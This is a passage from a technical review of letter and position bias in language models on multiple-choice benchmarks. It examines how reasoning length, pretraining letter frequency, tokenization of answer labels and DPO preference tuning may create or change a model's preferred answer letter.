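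Reasoning affected other models differently. In GPT-4.1 mini, it lowered the flip rate by 7.2 points and RStd by 1.4. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised RStd on ARC-Challenge even though accuracy improved. Both Li and colleagues and Hanna and Feng kept the letters in alphabetical order, so reasoning may have reduced a preference for certain letters, certain positions or both.

### A bias that grows with the length of the reasoning

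Xiao Wang's *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) most directly challenges the idea that reasoning removes the bias. It covers 13 configurations of models that reason before answering, on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA (very hard science questions). The models were the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning; two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs; and two base models prompted to think step by step.

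The study compares each question's position bias score with the length of the model's reasoning. In 12 of the 13 configurations, longer reasoning went with a higher score, even after controlling for accuracy. The partial correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, so length accounted for roughly 1% to 17% of the remaining variation in the score. In 12 configurations, the score also rose at every step from the shortest quarter of the reasoning texts to the longest.

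DeepSeek-R1's overall bias score was very low, at 0.019, but it was 0.071 in the longest quarter of its reasoning texts. *More Thinking, More Bias* interprets this as a sign that high accuracy hides the length effect without removing its cause. Tamba gives a similar warning about accurate models.

A correlation with length could arise simply because models write more on questions they find hard, and any existing preference has more influence when the model is unsure. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) shows that accuracy can be much lower when reasoning is long. On 500 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs got 91.1% right at its best length but only 24.4% among the longest tenth of its reasoning texts. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy in the longest tenth was just a few points below its peak. Controlling for accuracy partly addresses this explanation,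 but two questions with the same accuracy can still differ in how unsure the model is.

*More Thinking, More Bias* therefore also reports an experiment that cut the reasoning off at different points and let the model continue from there. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, 16% of the continuations from early points shifted towards the option in the preferred position, compared with 32% from late points. This is better evidence that the reasoning itself increases the bias. But the cuts were grouped by absolute position in the text, and only long texts reach the late groups, so harder questions may still explain part of the rise.

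The results for direct answers are evidence that question difficulty does not fully explain the link between longer reasoning and position bias. Position bias in direct answers was strong in Llama's instruction-tuned model and weak in Qwen's, and it was unrelated to the length of the reasoning, which was presumably measured in a separate run on the same question. If long reasoning only marked the questions on which a model is unsure, we would expect its direct answers to those questions to be more biased too.

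*More Thinking, More Bias* concludes that reasoning replaces the bias of direct answers with a different one. Hanna and Feng's results partly support this, since reasoning made Llama's accuracy more even across the letters but Qwen's less even on ARC-Challenge. If reasoning does replace the bias, we can learn little about the origin of the bias in direct answers by measuring bias in reasoned ones.

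### Why the studies disagree

The results in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues. When models wrote out their reasoning before choosing between investments, the estimated position bias grew in three small models and reversed direction in Qwen 3 8B. The two studies differ in model size, in how they measure bias and in the type of question.

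Model size is the weakest explanation. Li and colleagues found that reasoning cut the gap by two thirds for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and narrowed it slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 6.6 to 5.0 points on MMLU.

The choice of measure probably explains part of the conflict. Li and colleagues measure the size of the gap but not its direction. If a model did 5 points better at A than at D before reasoning, and 5 points better at D than at A after reasoning, the gap would be 5 both times. The investment study also estimates the direction of the bias, so it can detect the reversal.

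The models' choices became more deterministic when they reasoned, which may also have increased the investment study's estimates. In a choice model based on logits, less random choices make all the estimated effects larger, including the position term, unless the researchers rescale them. For example, in the additive model, doubling a content lead of 0.6 and an opposing offset of 0.5 raises the offset to 1.0 without changing the preferred option. This could explain some of the growth in the three models, but not the reversal in Qwen 3 8B, because rescaling never changes an estimate's sign.

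The kind of question is the most plausible remaining explanation. Reasoning that finds the correct answer to an MMLU question gives that option a larger lead on content, but a choice between a safer investment and a more profitable one has no correct answer, so reasoning may not produce a clear lead. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers some support, because the reasoning models it tested as judges resisted position effects much better on factual questions than on questions about which response people prefer. The comparison is imperfect because the study swapped the correct answer between two positions for the preference questions but compared first and last positions with random ones for the factual questions.

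Even on factual questions, the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on whether it reaches a clear answer. That would fit the higher bias scores for long reasoning texts, and it could explain the large gaps in Arabic and Chinese if the models reason less reliably in those languages.

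## Is the preference already there after pretraining?

A letter preference could arise without instruction tuning. Some letters are more common in ordinary text, and a model that cannot identify the right option may favour those letters. If this is the main cause, base models should already have the preference, and it should mostly favour A.

### From letter frequency to letter offset

Pretraining penalises a model for each token by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If token *i* comes next with frequency *p*ᵢ and the model gives it probability *q*ᵢ, the average penalty is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ, which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A model that has only these frequencies to go on therefore does best by giving each token a probability equal to its frequency.

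*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that when a model is less sure of the next token, and so spreads its probability more evenly over the vocabulary, its predictions are closer to the overall token frequencies. The study also identified individual neurons that push the predictions towards or away from those frequencies.

We can write this fallback as a letter offset in the additive model. Suppose the model adds λ log *f*ᵢ to the logit of each token, where *f*ᵢ is the token's frequency and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the model becomes less sure. The offsets of two letters then differ by λ log(*f*₁/*f*₂). If one letter is twice as common, it gains at most 0.69 logits over the other, enough to split the probability 67 to 33 between two otherwise equal options. The offset would vary with λ from question to question, which might be one reason subtracting a fixed offset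 did not make the answers agree in the tests by Ok and colleagues.

Unlike other letters, "A" and "I" are also common English words. "A" is an article that opens many sentences, and "I" is a pronoun that writers always capitalise. B, C and D occur mostly as initials, grades and labels. If the preference comes from ordinary word use, A should stand out from the other three. This assumes that the article and the option label share a token, which depends on the tokenizer.

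Letters also occur as list labels, where the pattern is different. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) counted these labels in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. "a)" was the most common, while "c)" appeared about 21 million times and "d)" about 11 million, probably because many lists end before a fourth item. Frequencies like these would favour A over D, which resembles the decline from A to D that Tamba found in weaker models.

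However, the counts can explain only a small offset, since the ratio between "c)" and "d)" gives at most 0.65 logits. In the radiator example, Phi-3-mini's combined letter and place offset for A was around 4 logits. Frequency alone could produce that only if A were about 55 times as common as the other letters.

### Relabelling B as I

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested the idea about common words directly in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from a yearly US Census Bureau survey. For each question, they averaged the probability of A over different orders of the options, then subtracted the probability A would have if every option were equally likely. All the models favoured A. The effect was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which came close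 to giving the same answer every time.

Because A always came first in that test, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran a second one to separate the effect of the letter from that of position. They used GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA, five older families of open models. They randomised the order of the options and the letter attached to each, and collected 3,000 responses from each model to each question. Responses to most questions showed both letter bias and position bias, but letter bias was more widespread. The preference for A also tended to be stronger than the preference for the first position, particularly in the smaller models.

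They then replaced the label B with I, so that a question might offer "A. Male" and "I. Female". Small models now favoured I instead of A. This is easier to explain if the models fall back on common words than if they learned their preference only from exam answer keys, because I is an unusual label for one of two options.

The switch to I may be weaker evidence of how models answer multiple-choice questions than it appears. After "Answer:", a small model that does not follow the format might begin a sentence with "I think", and the first-token readout would record this as a choice of option I. Similarly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models have a strong A-bias because the ability to answer questions in this format emerges only at larger sizes. They report the switch to I only for small models, and give no separate result for instruction-tuned ones.

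A third test used labels with more similar frequencies in written English, such as R, S, N and L. The share of questions with a statistically significant letter bias fell somewhat, but every model still showed a significant bias on most questions. With 3,000 responses per question, even a small preference is statistically significant, so this share does not measure how much weaker the bias became.

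Position bias grew substantially with the new labels. The models need not have gained a new preference, because a large letter offset can hide a place offset. Suppose two options are equally good, A has a letter offset of 4, and the first place has an offset of 0.5. The first option gets 98.9% of the probability when A comes first and 2.9% when A comes second. The average is 50.9%, barely above the 50% expected with no preference for the first place. Without the letter offset, the first option gets 62%.

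Frequency could therefore explain much of the letter bias in small, older models. It does not explain the letter bias that remained with the new labels, or the position bias that became visible.

### Base models that almost always choose the first option

Newer base models can favour one option even more strongly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 2 7B six sets of 52 to 100 opinion questions with numbered options. All three chose option 1 for at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and Llama and OLMo chose it for every question in five of the six.

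Liu and colleagues do not interpret these answers as value preferences. They excluded the base models from their analysis of values because they used a first-token readout, and the base models had not yet been trained to reply to such prompts with an option number.

The result is still useful for explaining the origin of letter bias because it shows that models can strongly favour one option in the readout before any instruction tuning. But option 1 always came first, so the models could have favoured either the symbol "1" or the first position.

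The percentages also overstate how strong the underlying preference must be. Suppose no option leads another by more than 0.2 logits on content. An offset slightly above 0.2 in favour of option 1 would then make the model choose it every time, even though option 1 would get only about 55% of the probability on a question with two options that are equal on content.

On questions like these, the content of the options probably does little to favour one over another. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the base models' answers over all orders of the options, the option texts had nearly equal probabilities. LLaMA-30B leaned towards A much less strongly on MMLU, where knowledge can decide the answer.

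Further training can quickly overwrite the habit of choosing option 1. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 2,500 examples whose answers matched either the Democratic or the Republican majority, in varying proportions. They then tested it on the original wordings of those questions. Among its answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mix. The mix would have made no difference if the model had kept choosing option 1.

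### Comparing base and tuned versions

If pretraining fixed the letter preference, a base model and its tuned version should favour the same letter. The table shows accuracy on MMLU when Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, then B, then C, then D, with RStd calculated from those four accuracies. Vicuna-33B is a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA-30B, whose size some sources round to 33B.

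| Model | Correct answer at A | At B | At C | At D | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B (base) | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 9.7 |
| Vicuna-33B (tuned) | 59.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 44.8% | 7.7 |
| Falcon-40B (base) | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% | 8.0 |
| Falcon-40B Instruct (tuned) | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 12.8 |

Both base models clearly prefer one letter, so the preference can exist without instruction tuning. But the favoured letter changed after tuning, from A in LLaMA to C in Vicuna, and from C to D in Falcon. Tuning also reduced the unevenness in one pair and increased it in the other. Some of the original pattern survived, since LLaMA and Vicuna both did worst when the correct answer was D, and both Falcon models did worst when it was A or B. The changes could reflect a different preference for letters or for positions.

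Other comparisons have had mixed results on whether tuning weakens the bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that A-bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. *RBCorr* (2026), which tested models on ten benchmarks with solved examples in the prompt, found that tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly over the labels than base versions did.

The kind of question may explain the difference. The survey questions have no answer that a model could work out from general knowledge, so greater capability does little to change a tuned model's answers. On a benchmark, greater accuracy can spread a tuned model's answers more evenly across the letters, even if its offset is as large as it was before tuning.

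Ok and colleagues measured flip rate and skew separately in 41 models, including 13 pairs of a base model and its tuned version from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The tuned versions usually had lower flip rates. But the flip rate and the pooled standard deviation moved in opposite directions in about 30% of the comparisons between two versions on one benchmark, and in about 16% of those where both changes were statistically clear.

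The pooled standard deviation is the flip rate multiplied by the skew, so if it rises while the flip rate falls, the skew must have risen. For example, if the flip rate falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the skew rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the pooled standard deviation rises from 0.04 to 0.06. The tuned model changes its answer on fewer questions, but on those questions it favours certain letters more strongly. Tuning can therefore strengthen the preference that shows when a model is unsure, even while making the model more stable overall.

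Some evidence suggests that pretraining matters more for other kinds of bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between pretrained models and measured cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. The resulting models were more similar to models with the same pretraining than to models with the same instruction data, and most kept the direction of their biases. Letter bias seems to depend less on pretraining, because the favoured letter changed in both of Zheng and colleagues' pairs. But two pairs are a small sample, and comparing finished releases cannot show which stage of tuning caused the change.

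### Answer keys in exam text

A model could also learn a letter preference from the exam questions and answers in its pretraining text. This preference would depend less on how common a letter is overall than on how often it follows a phrase such as "Answer:". If C were the most common letter there, the model would lower its average loss by leaning towards C whenever it did not know the answer. Unlike ordinary word use, answer keys could in principle favour any letter.

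In real exams, the correct answers are sometimes spread unevenly across the options. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* examined a national exam for doctors in Spain. In 2009 the correct answers were most often options 3 and 4, but the imbalance was gone in 2010 and did not return in the next three years.

*The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* found that correct answers in a veterinary college's exams were distributed across A to E, without favouring particular letters. It also notes that students learn to guess C and avoid E when they are unsure, a strategy that works only if answer keys favour C over E.

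An answer key that favours one letter would have little effect on a model trained on thousands of exams, unless many of the other keys favoured the same letter. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to count the letters that follow "Answer:" and similar phrases in a pretraining corpus. The Pile counts do not answer this question because they include all list labels, not just those given as answers. Even if the keys clearly favoured one letter, that alone would not explain why the LLaMA models tested by Zheng and colleagues differed in their preferences, since they were trained on the same data.

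### Models that favour other letters

Letter frequency alone predicts a preference for A, whether we count ordinary words or list labels. Among base models, LLaMA-30B fits this prediction, but Falcon-40B did best when the correct answer was at C. Llama 2 70B did best when it was at B, although its preference was much weaker. Among tuned models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured C and Falcon-40B Instruct did best when the correct answer was at D. The models that avoided D in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* fit the list-label counts better than the word counts, but a bias against the last option would produce the same result.

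A preference for the beginning or end of the list cannot explain every case that the frequency account leaves unexplained. B and C are in the middle of a four-option list, so if a model favours either of them, the bias must have some other source.

Word frequency is also a poor predictor of which ordinary words models favour. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as vegetables. In only 14 categories was the models' favourite answer also the one most common in text. "Carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers, while "potato", a more common word in text, accounted for 4 of 828. If models had drawn from the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have received 12% of the answers on average, instead of 63%.

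In *The One-Word Census*, more frequent words tended to receive more answers within a category, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The paper concludes that frequency affects which answers are available to a model, while something else selects among them. A multiple-choice prompt already supplies the labels, so there is less for frequency to explain.

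## Can the tokenizer make the option labels unequal?

A tokenizer could make the option labels unequal by using the same token for the label A and the article "A", since the label could then gain probability from ordinary English sentences. It could also split one label into more tokens than another, or have several alternative tokens for one letter when the readout scores only one of them.

### How one letter becomes several tokens

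The simplest kind of tokenizer gives every character one token. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a teaching guide, describes one with a vocabulary of 65 characters. D is then the same token in "Answer: D", "(D)" and "Denmark".

Byte-pair encoding also starts from single characters or bytes, but then builds longer tokens. A program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, merges that pair throughout the sample, and counts again. If a space followed by D is the most frequent pair at some step, " D" becomes a token. The program stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, which for Qwen is over 151,000 tokens, according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*.

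The single letters stay in the vocabulary, so a letter can have two tokens, one with a leading space and one without. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1, where "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. GPT-style vocabularies usually number the 256 single bytes first and then the merged tokens in the order they were merged. That would make " D" about the 168th merge, so it must be common in text. Llama 2 also has both forms, with "A" as token 29909 and " A" as token 319, as a forum answer in *Llama2 tokenizer duplicate ids* explains.

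The network receives only these numbers, so it has to learn from text that 35 and 423 stand for the same letter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. A letter with a space and the same letter without one had a cosine similarity of 0.56 to 0.60, compared with about 0.2 when the letters differed. The model has therefore learned that "D" and " D" are related, but it does not treat them as the same token.

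Letters can also merge with punctuation. Llama has single tokens for an opening bracket plus a letter, which caused the readout error in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, and a vocabulary could also contain "A." as one token. Because the smaller tokens are still available, a model can often produce the same text with different token sequences. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes models that replace the single token " Saturday" with a space token followed by "Saturday", which produces identical text.

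### How the labels could become unequal

One label might need more tokens than another. Suppose " A" is a single token with a probability of 0.30, but " D" takes two tokens, a space and then "D". If the space has a probability of 0.40 and "D" has a probability of 0.90 after it, the text " D" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and is more likely than " A". A first-token readout would still record A, because the probability of the first token is 0.30 for " A" and near zero for "D".

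The tokenizer is unlikely to make ordinary letters unequal as labels. Alzahrani and colleagues report that the tokenizers of all 11 models they tested encode the answer letters as single tokens. The risk is greater with unusual symbols or labels of several characters.

A label might also share its token with a common word. The embeddings of Llama 3.1 are weak evidence of this for A. With a leading space, B, C and D have an average similarity of 0.45 to one another, but A averages only 0.39 to the other three. Without the space, the corresponding figures are 0.34 and 0.32, so A stands out less. We would expect this if " A" is often an article and the other letters are not. However, an unusual embedding does not show that the model gives " A" a higher probability after "Answer:".

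Training might also give a model better representations of some tokens than others, because it sees frequent tokens more often. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) suggest that poorly formed token representations explain why models answer differently in formats that look alike to people. They restricted eight models to fixed sets of answers and compared the results with human labels. Answers with a leading space agreed better with the human labels in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, but the space made no difference for the Phi 3 models.

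In one of Hamilton and Mimno's examples, Llama 3.1 8B rated the similarity of "train" and "underground" differently depending on whether the permitted digits had a leading space. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 splits " 1" into a space and a "1", so the cause may not be a better-trained digit token. More importantly for letter bias, Hamilton and Mimno compared two forms of the whole set of answers, and a leading space creates no preference among A, B, C and D if it helps them all equally.

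Finally, the readout might score a form of the answer that the model would not write. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) shows how much this can distort the results. Jayakumar and Thilak asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, whether particular objects were present. Across 9,000 questions, its answers always began with " Yes" or " No", with a capital letter and a leading space. One scoring method instead compares the tokens "yes" and "no", which the model never produced.

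On the 3,000 hardest questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer, the model wrote "Yes" 45.2% of the time. The readout based on the unused tokens recorded "yes" 76.0% of the time. It recorded 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes" and none of its "Yes" answers as "no". The model's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the apparent preference for "yes" came entirely from the choice of tokens. A readout of answer letters could produce a false letter preference in the same way, though Jayakumar and Thilak did not test letters.

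Scoring more spellings of each answer can raise or lower accuracy. *RAMP* (Zeng, Oiao and colleagues, 2026) took the highest score among several spellings of "yes" and of "no" instead of scoring only the lowercase ones. On 500 questions about images, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 75.0% for SmolVLM-256M but fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for TinyLLaVA-1.1B.

### Unequal tokens and unequal frequencies

A token asymmetry is a difference in how the tokenizer encodes the labels. For example, D might take two tokens while A takes one, or A might share its token with a word while D does not. A frequency difference is a difference in how often people use the labels. The Pile contains about twice as many "c)" labels as "d)" labels, so a model trained on it would have this imbalance in its training data whatever tokenizer it used.

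Nowak and colleagues suggest that using "X" as an option label can also introduce bias, because people often use it to mark wrong answers. Changing the tokenizer would not remove that association, since it comes from the symbol's meaning rather than its encoding.

When a label shares a token with a word, the token's frequency includes both uses. Suppose a collection of text uses A as an answer label 100 times and as an article 1,000 times, and uses D only as an answer label, also 100 times. If the tokenizer has one token for both uses of A, that token is 11 times as frequent as the token for D. If it has a separate token for each use, the label tokens for A and D are equally frequent.

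For a model that falls back on token frequencies, the earlier formula gives an offset of λ log(*f*₁/*f*₂). With these numbers and λ = 0.2, A has an advantage of 0.2 × log 11 = 0.48 logits if the label and the article share a token, and none if they have separate tokens. The text is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the tokenizer.

The label A shares its token with the English article in both of its usual forms, "A" and " A". The article is normally "A" at the start of a line and " A" after a full stop. This sharing might help to explain why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw small models switch to I, another common word, when it replaced B as a label. A token such as "(A" is rarely an article, so if sharing is the cause, the preference for A should weaken when the model answers with bracketed labels and is scored on the bracketed tokens.

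### The space after "Answer:"

*Mind the Gap* is the most direct study of how tokenization affects multiple-choice answers. Prompts often end with "Answer:", and researchers disagree about how to tokenize the space that follows, although the completed text looks the same either way. They can put the space in the prompt as a separate token and score "A", "B", "C" and "D", or end the prompt at the colon and score " A", " B", " C" and " D".

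Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two methods in 15 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-Neo families, with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters. They used MMLU, ARC Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. On MMLU, every model was more accurate when the readout scored the letter together with its space, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of the 15.

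The table shows five of the models. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by the probability the model gave them, found the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, separate space | MMLU accuracy, joined space | Calibration error, separate space | Calibration error, joined space |
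|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17% | 60.28% | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 7.40 | 1.74 |

When the space before the answer letter was a separate token, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had the highest accuracy of the 15 models. Qwen 2.5 72B overtook it when the space and letter were joined in one token. Joining them also reduced calibration error in 12 of the 15 models. The largest accuracy gain on any benchmark was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on TruthfulQA. The text of *Mind the Gap* attributes this gain to HellaSwag, but the paper's full results show that the model gained only 1.3 points on that benchmark.

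A likely reason for the improvement is that the model has seen the joined form much more often in training than a separate space followed by "D". The tokenizer turns "Answer: D" into "Answer", ":" and " D".

A test with numbered options supports the view that tokenization causes the difference. When the researchers relabelled the options 1 to 4, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% with both methods. Its tokenizer splits " 1" into two tokens, so the model received the same input with either method.

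Joining the space to the answer letter worked better than keeping it separate, even though the separate space makes the answer token match the letters in the option list, which have no space before them. When the researchers added a space before each letter in the list, so that the joined form matched instead, its advantage shrank from 2.5 points to 1.4. Matching the list therefore does not explain why the joined form works better.

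The joined form still had an advantage when the prompt included five solved examples, and in Spanish, German, French, Hindi and Chinese. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, the difference was only half a point and not statistically significant.

### What accuracy leaves open

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, but not how often the models chose each letter. Their results show that the form of the label matters, but not that it makes models favour one label over another. The invented figures below illustrate the difference by giving a model's accuracy for each position of the right answer, with right answers split equally among the four letters.

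| Method | A | B | C | D | Overall accuracy | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate space | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 12.2 |
| Joined space, less bias | 64% | 62% | 62% | 60% | 62% | 1.4 |
| Joined space, more bias | 84% | 62% | 52% | 50% | 62% | 13.5 |

Accuracy rises by two points in both joined cases, but the letter bias almost disappears in one and grows in the other, so higher accuracy does not show that the bias has shrunk. Better calibration does not show this either, because it could come from a smaller letter offset or from a general change in the model's confidence.

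*Mind the Gap* also reports that the space affects accuracy more than the order of the options does. Across five random shuffles, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 61.1% and 62.1% when the space was tokenized separately from the letter, and tokenizing them together added 1.5 to 2.1 points each time. Letter bias could still be strong, because a random shuffle spreads the right answers over all the letters, so gains at a favoured letter largely cancel losses at the others.

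Studies of letter bias are also harder to compare because they don't all score the same token. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues scored the space and letter as one token, while Wang and colleagues, in both *My Answer is C* and *Look at the Text*, scored the letter as its own token after the space. Some of the gap between first-token and written answers in those two papers could therefore come from scoring a less natural token.

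### Do Llama and Qwen encode the letters differently?

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that when writing multiple-choice questions, Llama models most often put the right answer at A in two of three tasks, while Qwen3 models tended to put it at B. Writing questions is different from answering them, but a letter preference caused by the tokenizer might affect both.

The two families encode the letters in the same way, as far as the number of tokens goes:

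| Label | Tokens in Llama 3.1 | Tokens in Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A", "B", "C" or "D" | 1 | 1 |
| " A", " B", " C" or " D" | 1 | 1 |
| Separate space, then the letter | 2 | 2 |

The letters' token numbers seem to match too. A tokenizer test in *llama : add BPE pre-tokenization for Qwen2*, a change to a program that runs open models, encodes D as 35, the same number as in Llama 3.1. It encodes M, nine letters later, as 44, which is nine higher, so the numbers appear to follow the alphabet. A, B and C would then be tokens 32, 33 and 34.

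*Mind the Gap* scored letters with a leading space as single tokens in both families. Scoring the space and letter together rather than separately raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU from 69.38% to 70.99%. If Qwen split " A" into a space and "A", the two methods would have given identical results, as they did for numbers in Llama 3.1.

When Llama and Qwen encode the option labels in the same way, the tokenizer alone cannot explain why Llama favours A and Qwen favours B. It could contribute to a tendency both families share, such as a slight advantage for A that other causes outweigh in Qwen. The same token may also be more frequent in one family's training text than in the other's, but that difference comes from the data rather than the tokenizer.

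A model's preference can persist when the label tokens change. In *MORABLES*, Llama 3.3 tended to favour the second option whether the labels were letters or numbers. If Llama 3.3 splits labels as Llama 3.1 does, " B" is one token and " 2" is two.

Single-token labels do not guarantee balanced answers either. Zeng and colleagues gave image models the options "A. yes" and "B. no", then swapped yes and no. SmolVLM-256M switched between yes and no on 401 of 500 questions, which means it kept choosing the same letter. Qwen2.5-VL-3B switched on only 7 of 487. Both models have single tokens for A and B. Qwen was also far more accurate, so part of the difference may come from how sure each model was of the answer.

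Changes in the favoured letter during training are also hard to explain by the tokenizer, because developers normally keep the same one when they tune a model. For example, tuning LLaMA-30B into Vicuna-33B moved the favoured letter from A to C. Tuning could cause such a change indirectly if it altered the form of the answer, for instance from " C" to "C" or "(C", while the readout kept scoring the old form.

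*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) avoids much of this problem by counting the labels that models chose in sampled responses. It tested Qwen and Llama models on ten-option questions, with the right answers spread evenly from A to J. In both families, models trained on two-option questions chose A and B more often than the original models did, while models trained on ten-option questions chose all ten labels almost equally often.

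## Can preference tuning create or strengthen a letter preference?

Preference tuning could give a model a letter preference if the judgements used in tuning depend even slightly on the answer letter. It could also strengthen a preference the model already had, even if the tuning data contained no comparisons between answers to a multiple-choice question.

### When the compared responses are letters

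DPO is the easiest method to analyse because it trains the model directly on pairs of responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give the formula for its loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a prompt with chosen response *w* and rejected response *l*, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β*m*), with *m* = [log π(*w*) − log π(*l*)] − [log π_ref(*w*) − log π_ref(*l*)]

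Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, usually the same model before DPO. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin *m* starts at zero and grows as the model shifts towards the chosen response. The developer sets β, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off.

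Suppose every response is a single letter. The log-probability of a letter is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax sum. That sum is the same for both letters, so it cancels, and only logits remain:

*m* = (*z*_w − *z*_l) − (*z*_w^ref − *z*_l^ref)

In the additive model, each logit contains a letter offset that is the same for every question. Let *b*_A be the offset of A. If A is the chosen letter, raising *b*_A by a small amount lowers the loss at a rate of βσ(−β*m*). If A is the rejected letter, it raises the loss at the same rate, and if A is in neither response, it does nothing. Since *m* starts at zero and σ(0) is one half, the first training step pushes *b*_A upwards in proportion to

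(β/2) × (number of pairs with A chosen − number of pairs with A rejected) / (number of pairs)

Suppose A is the chosen letter in 300 of 1,000 pairs and the rejected letter in 200. The push on A is then (β/2) × 100/1,000, or 0.05β. If the other three letters split the remaining chosen and rejected places equally, each is chosen about 233 times and rejected about 267 times, so each is pushed down a third as hard as A is pushed up.

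A letter can therefore be common in preference data without tuning making the model favour it. If A appeared 400 times among the chosen responses and 400 times among the rejected ones, the initial push towards A would be zero. An uneven answer key does create a push. If each question has four options, the chosen response is the right letter and the rejected one is a random wrong letter, then a letter that is right 30% of the time is rejected only about 23% of the time, so tuning initially pushes the model towards it.

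The offset could become large in a model that can't use the content of the questions and so can only learn offsets. In the example, A appears in 500 pairs and is the chosen letter in 60% of them. The loss on those pairs is lowest when σ(β*b*) = 0.6, where *b* is A's gain over the other letters. That gives *b* = log(1.5)/β, or about 4.1 logits with β = 0.1. If the four letters started at 25% each, A would end at 95%.

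Pan and colleagues derive a general version of this result. At the optimum, DPO multiplies the reference probability of each response by a ratio raised to the power 1/β. The ratio is the response's share of the chosen responses divided by its share of the rejected ones. They assume that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which can't quite hold for single letters because the two letters in a pair always differ.

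A real model is unlikely to reach these optima, because developers usually stop training long before that point and the model can also use the content of the questions. Once it ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the factor σ(−β*m*) is close to zero and the pair hardly affects the offsets. Pairs from questions the model can't answer should therefore keep changing the offsets for longest. Because A normally labels the first option, the same pairs could create a preference for the first position instead of the letter.

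In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) applied DPO to Qwen3-8B with 8,000 commonsense questions, using the correct letter as the chosen response and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. Every training prompt carried a tag marking the right option, because they were studying whether the model would learn to follow the tag, but they also tested the model without tags. In that test, the right letter scored on average 14.9 logits higher than a randomly selected wrong letter with β = 0.05, 2.0 higher with β = 0.1, and about the same with β = 0.5. DPO on single letters can therefore change the letters' scores substantially when β is small.

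In the same experiment, the untuned Qwen3 gave A for all 300 test questions, so DPO did not create the preference for A seen after tuning. After DPO with β = 0.5, the readout again gave A for all 300, and with β = 0.1 it gave A for 221 to 229 of them when there was no tag.

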